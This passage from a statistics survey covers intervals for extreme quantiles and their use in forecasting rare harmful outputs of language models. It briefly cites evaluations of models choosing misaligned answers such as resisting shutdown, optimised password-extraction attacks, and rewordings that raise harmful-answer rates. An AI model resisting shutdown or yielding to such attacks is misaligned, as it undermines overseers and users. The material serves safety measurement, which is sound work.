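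Their simulations also show that choosing a model on weak evidence can reduce coverage. The generalized extreme value distribution includes families with heavy, exponential and bounded tails, and in one version of the simulations a program picked the family from the sign of the estimated tail index. With 25 maxima and a true index of 0.2, this lowered the coverage of the profile-likelihood interval from 94.1% to 84.4%. In most of the misses, the estimated index was negative, so the program fitted a bounded distribution to data from an unbounded one, and the whole interval fell below the true value.

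An interval for a high quantile is also easy to misread. From 58 yearly rainfall maxima near Morelia in Mexico, Bolívar and colleagues estimated that a year's maximum has a 1% chance of exceeding 101 mm, with an interval for that level from 83 to 132 mm. They associate floods with levels above 200 mm and conclude that a flood within 100 years is extremely unlikely. But under their fitted distribution, the chance of at least one year above 200 mm in a century is about 4%, without allowing for sampling error. The interval is for the 1% level, and the largest value in 100 years will often be well above that level.

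Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series*, proposed the simulation method for data in which extreme values cluster in time. They compared it with the delta method on simulated series of 360 to 10,800 days. From each series of n days, they estimated the level that a single day's value exceeds with probability 1/n, which is a quantile at the edge of the data. The results below are for two of their models, both with strong clustering.

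| Days | Blocks | Heavy tail: symmetric | Heavy tail: asymmetric | Exponential tail: symmetric | Exponential tail: asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 12 | 77% | 88% | 71% | 81% |
| 3,600 | 20 | 84% | 93% | 77% | 85% |
| 3,600 | 120 | 87% | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| 10,800 | 30 | 83% | 93% | 81% | 87% |

The asymmetric intervals covered the true value more often than the symmetric ones in every row, but still less than 95% of the time. With only 30 blocks, the symmetric intervals had 81% to 83% coverage even when the data spanned 10,800 days, so the number of maxima matters more than the number of days they are taken from. Carl and colleagues report coverage but not interval lengths or which side the misses fell on, so we can't tell from their tables how much of the gain comes from longer intervals. Their proof that coverage approaches 95% assumes that the bias from the block approximation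 vanishes.

### Heavy tails with larger samples

*Confidence regions for high quantiles of a heavy tailed distribution* (Peng and Qi, 2006) compares three methods on samples of 1,000 scores. (The paper's "tail index" is 1/ξ.) The first method is the log-scale interval, and the second is a likelihood-ratio interval, a form of profile likelihood that allows for the randomness of the threshold. The third, data tilting, weights the scores as equally as possible while making the estimated quantile match a candidate value. If the weights are still too unequal, the evaluator rejects the candidate. The interval contains the candidates that are not rejected, so the data determine how far it extends on each side of the estimate.

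They drew 10,000 samples from each of six heavy-tailed distributions and computed nominal 90% intervals for the scores that 1% and 0.1% of cases exceed, with k ranging from 20 to 300. Data tilting generally had the most accurate coverage, especially for large k, where the Pareto approximation is poorer. It also gave the shortest intervals in most cases, although they compared lengths only for two of the distributions and the 1% target. With samples of 200 the ranking was similar, except that the likelihood-ratio interval came last. The likelihood-ratio interval therefore won't necessarily do well on exceedances that are only approximately Pareto, even though it did well in small samples of exact block maxima.

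Empirical likelihood for quantiles, which assumes nothing about the tail, covered the 0.1% target in only 60% of the samples. It could not have done much better, because 1,000 scores are too few to bound that target without a model of the tail.

Peng and Qi also derive the coverage error of the log-scale interval. One part of this error is inversely proportional to the square of ln(k/(np)). It arises because the usual formula leaves out the error in the threshold, which matters less the further the evaluator extrapolates. In the main example, it lowers coverage by about 0.2 percentage points. But if the evaluator uses the same 100 exceedances to estimate the score that one response in 200 exceeds, which is exceeded half as often as the threshold, the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of only about 74%. Order statistics are the better choice for a quantile this far inside the data.

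Gardes and Maistre (2023), in *Nonparametric asymptotic confidence intervals for extreme quantiles*, extend order-statistic intervals to quantiles outside the range of the data. Their method starts from ranks instead of the pivot used for most intervals in this field. For any continuous distribution, the share of the distribution above the jth largest of n scores has the same sampling distribution as the jth smallest of n uniform random numbers. Extrapolating from a ranked score to a quantile beyond the largest score requires a model of the tail. Gardes and Maistre assume a heavy tail and prove that coverage approaches the nominal level under a condition on how quickly the tail approaches its Pareto shape. Their intervals therefore avoid the normal approximation for ξ̂ but still depend on the extrapolation.

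### Bias from the threshold

All these methods assume that the scores above the threshold follow the limiting distribution, but at any finite threshold they follow it only approximately. A larger k reduces sampling error but usually makes the approximation worse. In the main example, raising k from 100 to 1,000 would cut the standard error of ξ̂ from 0.05 to 0.016, but the tail would then be the top 10% of scores instead of the top 1%. Extrapolation magnifies any resulting bias. If ξ̂ is too high by 0.05 on average, the estimated quantile is too high by a factor of 1,000^0.05, or 1.41.

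The interval does not reflect this bias, because it measures only how much the estimate would vary between samples, and the bias is the same in every sample. A bootstrap has the same weakness, because it repeats the same analysis with the same k.

Suppose, for example, that scores are exponential with mean 1. The 1% threshold is 4.6, and the Hill estimator based on the top 100 of 10,000 scores averages about 0.18, although the true tail index is zero. Weissman's formula then gives about 16.3 for the score that one response in 100,000 exceeds, with a log-scale interval from 12.7 to 20.9. The true value is 11.5, which is below the interval. Fitting the full generalized Pareto distribution would avoid this bias, because that family includes the exponential tail, but the interval would be wider.

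Here the error is on the cautious side, but it can be dangerous if the tail becomes heavier beyond the data, for example because a second, rarer kind of failure dominates there. Suppose most scores follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 0.25, but one response in 10,000 shows a different behaviour whose scores start at 20 and have tail index 0.5. A sample of 10,000 contains no response of the second kind 37% of the time. The estimate of the score that one response in 100,000 exceeds is then about 18, and the log-scale interval ends near 25, well below the true value of 63.

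Haeusler and Segers point out that choosing k to minimise the mean squared error leaves a bias comparable to the standard error, so the usual intervals have the wrong coverage even in very large samples. In the common case where the bias grows in proportion to k/n, this bias is 0.71 standard errors. A nominal 95% interval for the tail index then covers the true value about 89% of the time, and nearly all of its misses are on one side. They also found that bias can add to an interval's other errors or cancel them, depending on its sign. Good coverage in one simulation may therefore be a coincidence that does not hold for another distribution.

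The usual check is a stability plot, which shows the estimated tail index at many thresholds. The analyst looks for a threshold above which the estimates stop drifting. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* includes such a plot for the rainfall data, with intervals that hold for all the thresholds at once. Carl and colleagues did something similar with 5,217 daily returns of a world share index. They chose blocks of 104 days because the estimates looked stable for blocks of that length or longer, which they took as a sign that the bias was negligible. A stability plot can show that a threshold is too low, but it can't show whether the tail changes beyond the largest observation. In the example with two kinds of failure, a sample without the second kind would still give a stable plot.

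### What a guarantee costs

*On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (Sasaki and Wang, 2022) proves that no confidence interval for the tail index can both stay valid for every tail close to a Pareto distribution and be about as short as sampling error allows. The paper considers a family of tails that can depart from the Pareto shape in any way, up to a stated limit. Any interval with correct coverage for the whole family has an expected length of at least a constant times the worst bias that a member of the family can cause, even when the data are exactly Pareto.

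This is because some tails in the family produce samples that are almost indistinguishable from Pareto samples but have a different tail index. An interval that is valid for both must usually contain both values, whichever tail produced the data. Changing the balance between the two arms doesn't remove this requirement, so the choice between symmetric and asymmetric intervals is secondary once bias is as large as sampling error.

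Sasaki and Wang therefore build an "honest" interval by adding the worst-case bias to the usual margin. For the tail index it is

ξ̂ ± (1.96ξ̂ + B)/√k,

where B is an upper limit on the bias, multiplied by √k. For a quantile, they multiply this margin by ln(k/(np)) and apply it as a share of the estimate, so their interval is itself symmetric. The data cannot supply B without further assumptions. As a rule of thumb, they allow for a bias of up to 10% of the tail index. An evaluator who tries every k between half the chosen value and the full value must also replace 1.96 with 2.54.

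They tested the intervals on simulated samples of up to 1,000 scores. The target was the 99th percentile, which lies inside data of that size. The table shows the results for 1,000 scores and a tail index of 0.5.

| Departure from a Pareto tail | Usual interval: coverage | Average length | Honest interval: coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 3.0 | 99% | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 78% | 4.2 | 99% | 9.4 |
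| Large | 85% | 5.3 | 98% | 10.6 |

The honest interval is two to two and a half times as long, and its coverage is higher than required. For the exact Pareto tail in the first row, the interpolated order-statistic interval is typically about 6.7 long, has close to 95% coverage and needs no bound on the bias. The honest tail interval therefore offers little for quantiles within the data and is mainly useful for those that order statistics cannot reach.

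In the main example, the 10% rule widens the symmetric interval from 0.32 to 1.68 times the estimate to −0.02 to 2.02 times. Applying the same margin on the logarithmic scale gives 0.36 to 2.78, which keeps the lower limit positive. The wider interval protects only against departures no larger than the rule allows. With two kinds of failure and a sample that contains only the first, the honest interval ends near 27, or near 30 on the logarithmic scale, but the true quantile is 63.

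## Forecasting the worst behaviour of language models from small tests

A developer who has tested 1,000 queries may want to know how risky the worst of the next 100,000 will be. Jones and colleagues estimate this by extrapolating the tail of the elicitation probabilities, and Angell and colleagues make similar forecasts for unseen queries. In tests on language models, Jones and colleagues' forecasts were usually of the right order of magnitude, but their method doesn't provide an interval. An interval derived from the method's assumptions is very wide.

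### A line through the ten highest scores

The method needs each test query's elicitation probability p, which is informative even if no response in the test is harmful. It converts p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37.

The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share S(ψ) of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

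ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

This is an exponential tail, whose tail index is zero. Jones and colleagues fit the line by ordinary least squares to the ten highest test scores, estimating the share above each score from its rank. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−e^(−Q(n))).

In the following example, the fitted score rises by 0.23 each time queries become ten times rarer. A test of 1,000 queries covers roughly the first two rows, and the last two rows are extrapolated.

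| Share of queries above | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.40 | 0.0017% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.17 | 0.016% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.94 | 0.10% |

Jones and colleagues use the extrapolated quantiles to forecast three measures of deployment risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries, and its forecast is the quantile that one query in n exceeds. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. They forecast it by finding how rare a query must be for the extrapolated line to reach that threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. They forecast it by drawing n elicitation probabilities from the test distribution with the extrapolated tail attached, then calculating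 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would answer a query with one specific harmful sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. The researchers then divided the queries into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, used each test set to forecast the highest probability in the deployment set, and compared the forecast with the actual value.

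They measured accuracy by the log error, the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual value. A log error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. For comparison, they also used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores.

| Measure | Mean log error, line through the top ten | Mean log error, log-normal |
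|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the mean log error from 2.15 to 1.29.

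Some of the errors behind these averages were very large. If 72% of the forecasts had log errors of at most 1 and the overall mean was 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors involve probabilities too small to matter much in practice, and the mean absolute error was below 0.02 in every setting.

The log errors were much smaller when the behaviour was more common. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 or 500 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking for a keyword. The mean log error for the worst query was 0.17. In another, they forecast the highest probability, across many system prompts, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned answer, such as resisting shutdown. The mean log error was 0.06, and only 24% of the forecasts were too low.

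### Accuracy is not coverage

In these experiments, an interval from one tenth of the forecast to ten times the forecast had 72% coverage on average. That figure averages over many substances, models and test sizes, and the coverage for any one of them could be far higher or lower. The interval would also have the same relative width however steeply the ten highest scores rose, although a steeper line magnifies errors in the extrapolation. A developer therefore cannot claim 72% confidence in such an interval for a new model and a new behaviour.

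The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, so a developer who treated them as upper bounds would have been wrong that often. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

The regression that fits the line also produces a standard error, but it is much too small. Ordinary regression assumes that the points scatter independently around the line, but ranked scores are not independent, because each limits how high or low its neighbours can be. If the tenth highest score is unusually high, the nine above it probably are too. The sorted points therefore look close to a line even when the line has the wrong slope.

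The size of the problem follows from results in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). The depth of a score is −ln S, where S is the probability that a query scores higher, so one query in e^y exceeds a score at depth y. For any continuous distribution, the gaps in depth between successive scores are independent, and the gap between the i-th highest score and the next is exponential with mean 1/i. In a large test, the depth of the highest score therefore has a standard deviation of 1.28, compared with 0.32 for the tenth highest, and the depths of the ninth and tenth have a correlation of 0.95. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the rise in score per unit of depth varies between tests by about 43% of its average, while the regression formula typically gives a figure of about 11% for this variation.

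### Predicting the worst query

A confidence interval is meant to contain a fixed quantity, such as the score that one query in 100,000 exceeds. The highest score among the next 100,000 queries is random, so forecasting it requires a prediction interval, which contains a future observation with a stated probability.

Even when the developer knows the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities, the worst of n queries can differ from the one-in-n quantile, which is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The chance that none of n queries exceeds this quantile is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%, so the worst query is above it in 63% of deployments. In 95% of deployments, the worst query lies between the one-in-0.27n and one-in-39n quantiles. In the earlier example, where n is 100,000 and the one-in-n quantile is 0.10%, that range is 0.04% to 0.8%.

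The method of Jones and colleagues underestimated 34% of the time. They say that an unbiased method should do so half the time, but a forecast of the exact one-in-n quantile would do so 63% of the time, so their line must tend to overestimate that quantile. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that, when the tail is straight, the usual rank formula places the highest test scores at depths that are too shallow on average, which makes the fitted line too steep. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from about 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment has.

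A prediction interval for a straight tail can use the same theory. Let Z be the tenth highest test score and σ̂ the average amount by which the nine higher scores exceed it. The ratio

(highest deployment score − Z)/σ̂

is a pivot, because its distribution depends only on the two sample sizes and the number of scores used. If the deployment is R times larger than a large test, the probability that the ratio is at most t is the average of

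(1 + Re^(−tG/9))^(−10)

over a gamma-distributed G with shape 9. For R = 100, the ratio is below 3.9 in 2.5% of cases and above 17.3 in another 2.5%. The equal-tailed 95% prediction interval therefore runs from Z + 3.9σ̂ to Z + 17.3σ̂.

In the example, Z is −2.63 and σ̂ is 0.1. Converted back to elicitation probabilities, the intervals are:

| 95% interval for a forecast of 0.10% | Limits |
|---|---|
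| Worst of 100,000 queries, tail known exactly | 0.04% to 0.8% |
| One-in-100,000 quantile, tail estimated from ten scores | 0.009% to 5% |
| Worst of 100,000 queries, tail estimated from ten scores | 0.008% to 9% |

Most of the interval's width comes from estimating the slope with only ten scores. Using more scores would narrow it but risk more bias. If only the upper limit matters, the one-sided 95% prediction bound is Z + 15.0σ̂, or 4.6%.

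These intervals assume exact elicitation probabilities. If the developer estimates them by sampling, the queries with the highest observed failure frequencies will include some that failed unusually often by chance. A query with no observed failures also has an estimated score of minus infinity. Jones and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing 500 responses per query when fewer than ten queries had produced any failure in 100 responses.

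### When the line does not continue

The prediction interval covers the randomness of ranked scores but not a change in the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise in the ranks, which has the same distribution for every model apart from the scale of the model's tail. The second comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. The third arises when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test missed, and it always makes the forecast too low.

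Their tests on real prompts show that the errors can be serious. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to scores from 250 prompts underestimated the worst of 2,050 deployment prompts by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times larger.

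Better statistics cannot predict scores on a kind of prompt that is absent from the test and unrelated to the prompts in it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that the existing forecasting method works. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, and use the squared forecast error as the training loss. In their main method, the loss can push each score only downward, which discourages the model from becoming predictable by becoming riskier.

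One experiment used a small language model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced it by factors below 6. In a navigation task with rare traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward.

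Part of this success comes from narrowing the spread of the log-probabilities, which reduces the forecast error even when the tail keeps its shape. In a harder version of the password task, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185, but after the researchers restored the original spread, the forecast was worse than before training. A gentler version of the method limits both the fall in risk and the change in spread. It reduced the squared error by factors of 4.4 on the password task and 3.2 on WildChat, and most of that gain remained after the same adjustment.

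The bootstrap intervals for these factors are asymmetric, as expected for ratios. The 95% interval is 3.5 to 5.6 for the factor of 4.4, and 2.3 to 4.4 for the factor of 3.2. For the factor of 185 it is 46 to 1,157, which extends seven times as far above the estimate as below it. Each interval is based on only five training runs, which is very few for a bootstrap. All three are intervals for how much training improves the forecast, not for the worst query in deployment.

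Training cannot remove the noise in the ranks either. For the sample sizes in the password task, a forecast that uses the ten highest scores, and shifts and scales with them, can reduce the mean squared noise by at most about half.

### Estimates of tail shape can mislead

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) is the most direct challenge to tail estimates for language models. Zhou asked whether the tail index can distinguish models that look equally toxic by simpler measures. Four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 text openings from a toxicity benchmark, and the Detoxify classifier scored every completion between 0 and 1.

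Before the main run, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models had to pass:

- The confidence interval for the difference in mean severity lies within a small tolerance around zero.
- The same holds for the difference in the average of the worst 10% of scores.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution.
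- The estimated tail index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentile points.

A difference in tail index then counted only if it exceeded 0.10 and the two confidence intervals did not overlap.

The sample-size check revealed the first false result. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to one model's inputs, and the estimated tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, with data that passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold in each condition, so the 0.28 difference had a standard error of about 0.26. The pilot's confidence intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, also overlapped widely, so a reader who checked them would not have been misled.

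The upper limit of the scores caused a more serious error:

| Model | Tail index from raw scores, top 5% | Tail index after transformation, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | −0.179 |

The raw scores appear to have extremely heavy tails. A tail index of 1.21 would imply an infinite mean, which is impossible for scores that can't exceed 1. Most completions scored close to 0 and a few close to 1, which resembles a heavy tail until the scores reach their limit. When Zhou raised the threshold to the top 1%, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo changed to −1.01 because many of the remaining scores were just below 1.

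Zhou removed the limit by converting each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)). The generalized Pareto distribution then fitted all four models at the top 1%, with tail indices near or slightly below zero. But the transformation cannot recover differences that the classifier did not measure. It gave scores between 0.995 and 0.998 to a violent threat in a story, a rant about football and a quoted argument.

The stability check caught a third false result, a difference of 0.139 between two models at the 97th percentile. Their intervals did not overlap there, but the difference did not hold at the other four thresholds. An evaluator who tried several thresholds and reported only the 97th percentile would have presented the difference as real.

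No pair of models passed every check, but this is only weak evidence that their tails have the same shape. Only one of the six pairs was similar enough on the simpler measures to compare. Its tail indices differed by 0.095, slightly less than the required 0.10. Zhou made this final comparison with the top 1% of 30,000 scores, or about 300 per model, which is fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. The standard error of the difference is about 0.08 with that many scores, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of 0.10.

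### What an unreliable tail index means for forecasts

A forecast of a high quantile can be useful even when the tail index is uncertain, because the index has little effect on short extrapolations. Let σ be the scale of the tail at the threshold. The table shows how far above the threshold the quantile lies for three tail indices.

| Tail index | Ten times rarer than the threshold | 1,000 times rarer |
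|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.06σ | 4.99σ |
| 0 | 2.30σ | 6.91σ |
| 0.1 | 2.59σ | 9.95σ |

An error of 0.1 in the tail index changes the shorter extrapolation by about 12%, but the longer one by 28% to 44%. By Zhou's formula, an evaluator needs about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 difference in their tail indices. Zhou's findings show that the data behind a long extrapolation will rarely be enough to check its shape. They do not refute Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which have a different target and did reasonably well in direct tests.

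Jones and colleagues assume that the tail index is zero on their scale instead of estimating it. This removes a large source of noise, but the ten highest scores are too few to confirm the assumption, since an estimate from ten values would have a standard error of about 0.3. Their score also has no upper limit, so exact elicitation probabilities do not create the artificial ceiling that Zhou found.

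### Averages over the worst responses

An evaluator can avoid extrapolation by averaging the worst cases already in the data. The average of the worst 5% of scores, known in finance as the conditional value at risk, reflects how bad those cases are as well as where the tail begins. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) calculated this average for eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The study combined their judgements into a harm score H between 0 and 1, and analysed −ln(1 − H), which spreads out the scores near 1.

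The tail averages ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. Each is based on about 45 prompts. Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times and obtained 95% intervals of 1.31 to 2.00 for the first model and 6.89 to 10.17 for the second. They used the same resampled prompts for every model, so they could also calculate intervals for the differences between models. The interval excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs. Using intervals for the differences is better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because it removes the variation from some prompts being harder for every model.

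The intervals are percentile bootstrap intervals, which tend to be too low when a few large values dominate an average. They also treat a curated list of prompts as a random sample and don't account for any systematic error by the judges, some of which were also models under test.

The tail averages may not have added much to the ordinary averages. Both rank the eleven models in the same order, except that two neighbours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, swap places. In the results of Abhishek and colleagues, every pair of models with a twofold difference in the tail also differs by a factor of at least 2.8 in the ordinary average. These results do not support their statement that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail.

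## Intervals when failures are sampled more often than they occur

An evaluator who sees too few failures can use importance sampling, which means sampling from a second distribution in which failures are common and weighting each one to correct for the difference. The weight is the failure's probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the second distribution, so a failure that the second distribution makes 1,000 times more common counts as one thousandth of a failure. This can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but the intervals are reliable only if the second distribution produces every important kind of failure often enough, and the evaluator may not be able to tell from the sample whether it does.

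### A worked example

Suppose a model answers one fixed query harmfully in 0.01% of responses. Blunt harmful answers make up 0.002% of all responses, and harmful answers disguised as fiction make up 0.008%. Under the second distribution, 10% of responses are blunt failures and 40% are disguised ones. Every failure then has the same weight, because 0.002%/10% and 0.008%/40% both equal 0.0002.

If the evaluator draws 1,000 responses from the second distribution and finds 500 failures, the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.01%. In general, let P(x) be the probability of response x under the tested model and Q(x) its probability under the second distribution, and let f(x) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate from n responses is

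p̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

It is correct on average if Q can produce every failure that P can, because dividing by Q(x) cancels the extra frequency. Its variance is

(1/n)[Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − p²],

where the sum runs over all possible failures. In the example, the standard error is 3.2% of the rate. Direct sampling would need 10 million responses for the same precision, 10,000 times as many.

The best second distribution produces only failures, in the same relative proportions as the tested model. Every weight then equals p and the variance is zero. But calculating those weights requires p, the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate, so in practice evaluators approximate this distribution.

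### When a kind of failure is missing

Now suppose that 50% of responses from the second distribution are blunt failures but only 0.1% are disguised ones. The weights become 0.00004 for a blunt failure and 0.08 for a disguised one. The true standard error is 80% of the rate, but the variance is still 16 times smaller than with direct sampling.

A sample of 1,000 responses contains no disguised failure 37% of the time. The estimate is then about 0.002%, one fifth of the true rate. Its estimated standard error is 3.2% of that estimate, because the 500 or so blunt failures all have the same weight, and the 95% interval runs from 0.0019% to 0.0021%. The estimate and its standard error both depend on the same few large weights, so they are too small in the same samples. When a symmetric interval misses the true rate, it is therefore nearly always too low.

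Other common intervals have the same problem:

| Interval | No disguised failure sampled (37% of tests) | One sampled (37% of tests) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0019% to 0.0021% | −0.006% to 0.026% | 63% |
| Log scale | 0.0019% to 0.0021% | 0.002% to 0.048% | 61% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.0019% to 0.0021% | 0.002% to 0.026% | about 62% |
| Range-based (empirical Bernstein) | 0% to 0.084% | 0% to 0.116% | nearly 100% |

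Neither the log scale nor the bootstrap helps when the sample contains no disguised failure. The range-based interval covers the true rate because it allows for the largest possible weight, but it is very wide, and the evaluator must know that no failure has a weight above 0.08.

The normal interval has the same 63% coverage as the Wald interval for a direct test with one expected failure. Coverage here depends on the expected number of heavily weighted failures, not the total number of failures. With 10,000 responses, the evaluator expects ten heavily weighted failures, and coverage rises to about 93%.

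A useful warning sign is a low effective sample size, which for the sampled failures is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the effective sample size. With 500 blunt failures and one disguised failure, the effective sample size is only 1.6, because a single response determines most of the estimate. With the same 500 blunt failures and no disguised failure, the effective sample size is 500, even though the estimate is five times too low. A low effective sample size is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one does not show that the estimate is sound.

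Another common check is whether the weights of all responses, including harmless ones, average about 1. This can reveal a badly wrong calculation, but not a missing rare failure, because the disguised failures contribute only 0.00008 to that average. A better check is to calculate the weights of failures from other sources, such as user reports or red-teaming. A very large weight shows that the second distribution rarely produces failures like that one.

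### What a guaranteed bound requires

The evaluator can limit the weights by drawing some responses from the tested model. If a tenth of the responses come from that model, no weight can exceed 10. The variance of the estimate is then at most that of direct sampling with a tenth as many responses.

Guarding against missed failures still takes a large sample with this mixture. In a sample of 1,000, about 100 responses come from the tested model. If the second distribution never produces some kind of failure, only those 100 responses can reveal it. If none of them do, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on its rate, which is 300 times the total failure rate in the example.

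*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "sound" as formal verification does, to mean that a bound must hold whenever its assumptions do. Matching direct counts in past tests is not enough for an importance-sampling estimate to meet this stricter standard. The evaluator needs either a proven limit on the weights or enough direct samples to rule out the missing failures.

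### Large savings when failures are concentrated

The best evidence on coverage comes from *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote nine templates for school maths problems, each with about 100,000 versions, and tested three language models. They counted a failure when the majority vote among several answers to the same problem was wrong. The second distribution favoured problems that the model often got wrong.

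Failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues ran a search procedure for ten rounds to learn which names and numbers accompanied failures. They then mixed the learned distribution with uniform sampling, which made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the mixture.

They calculated 99% normal intervals and checked them on 100 sets of samples against a reference value from one billion resampled draws. They counted a saving only if 98 to 100 of the intervals contained the reference value. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, compared with uniform sampling and Clopper-Pearson intervals of the same width.

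That result was exceptional. With 10% uniform sampling, the median saving across 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes was about 2.8-fold, and only six exceeded tenfold. For the same Gemini model and template, the saving was 1.06-fold with 4 votes and 156-fold with 16. More votes removed scattered errors and left those that the model made consistently.

The coverage check is informative but coarse. An interval procedure with 97% coverage would pass it 42% of the time, and one with 95% coverage 12% of the time. An evaluator testing a new model also has no reference value to check against. The reported savings are based on reusing the responses from the search rounds, but without reuse the evaluator would need at most twice as many responses.

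The paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, which means a failure rate of 0.001%, but the lowest nonzero failure rate it estimated was 0.017%. The difference affects the risk of missing failures. In a million draws with 10% uniform sampling, a rate of 0.017% produces about 17 failures in the uniform part alone, compared with about one at a rate of 0.001%.

Kim and colleagues describe the ideal distribution as one that samples each problem in proportion to its chance of failure. This is correct if each problem either always fails or never does. If outcomes are random, the variance is smallest when sampling is proportional to the square root of that chance. Suppose 1% of problems fail 90% of the time and the rest fail once in 10,000 attempts. Sampling in proportion to the chance of failure then has exactly the same variance as uniform sampling, because failures on the other problems get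 large weights. Compared with uniform sampling, the square-root rule reduces the variance by a factor of 31, and the proportional rule mixed with 10% uniform sampling reduces it by a factor of about 10.

### Harmful answers to fixed queries

Angell and colleagues instead estimated how often a model answers a particular query harmfully. For the 313 harmful requests described earlier, they compared weighted estimates from 1,000 responses with direct counts from 10,000 for each of five models. Most estimates were close to the direct counts, and the researchers report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses overall. They also report that 500 weighted responses can estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a direct sample of 500 would contain at least one failure only 5% of the time.

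The weighted estimates come without intervals. The direct counts are also uncertain, since 10 failures in 10,000 responses give a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. Because the comparison leaves out queries with no failures in the direct sample, it provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 enters the comparison only if its direct estimate is at least ten times that rate.

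Some of the weighted estimates are far smaller still, such as 5 in a trillion for one query to Phi-4. That estimate could be correct, or it could be too low because the second distribution missed the most likely form of failure. A direct sample of 10,000 with no failures could show only that the rate was below about 0.03%.

A language model rewrote each of 309 requests 25 times, and the rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates favours overestimates, but direct sampling confirmed that the difference was real. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 responses to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the rewrites with the highest estimates.

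Angell and colleagues used these estimates to forecast the worst of n unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

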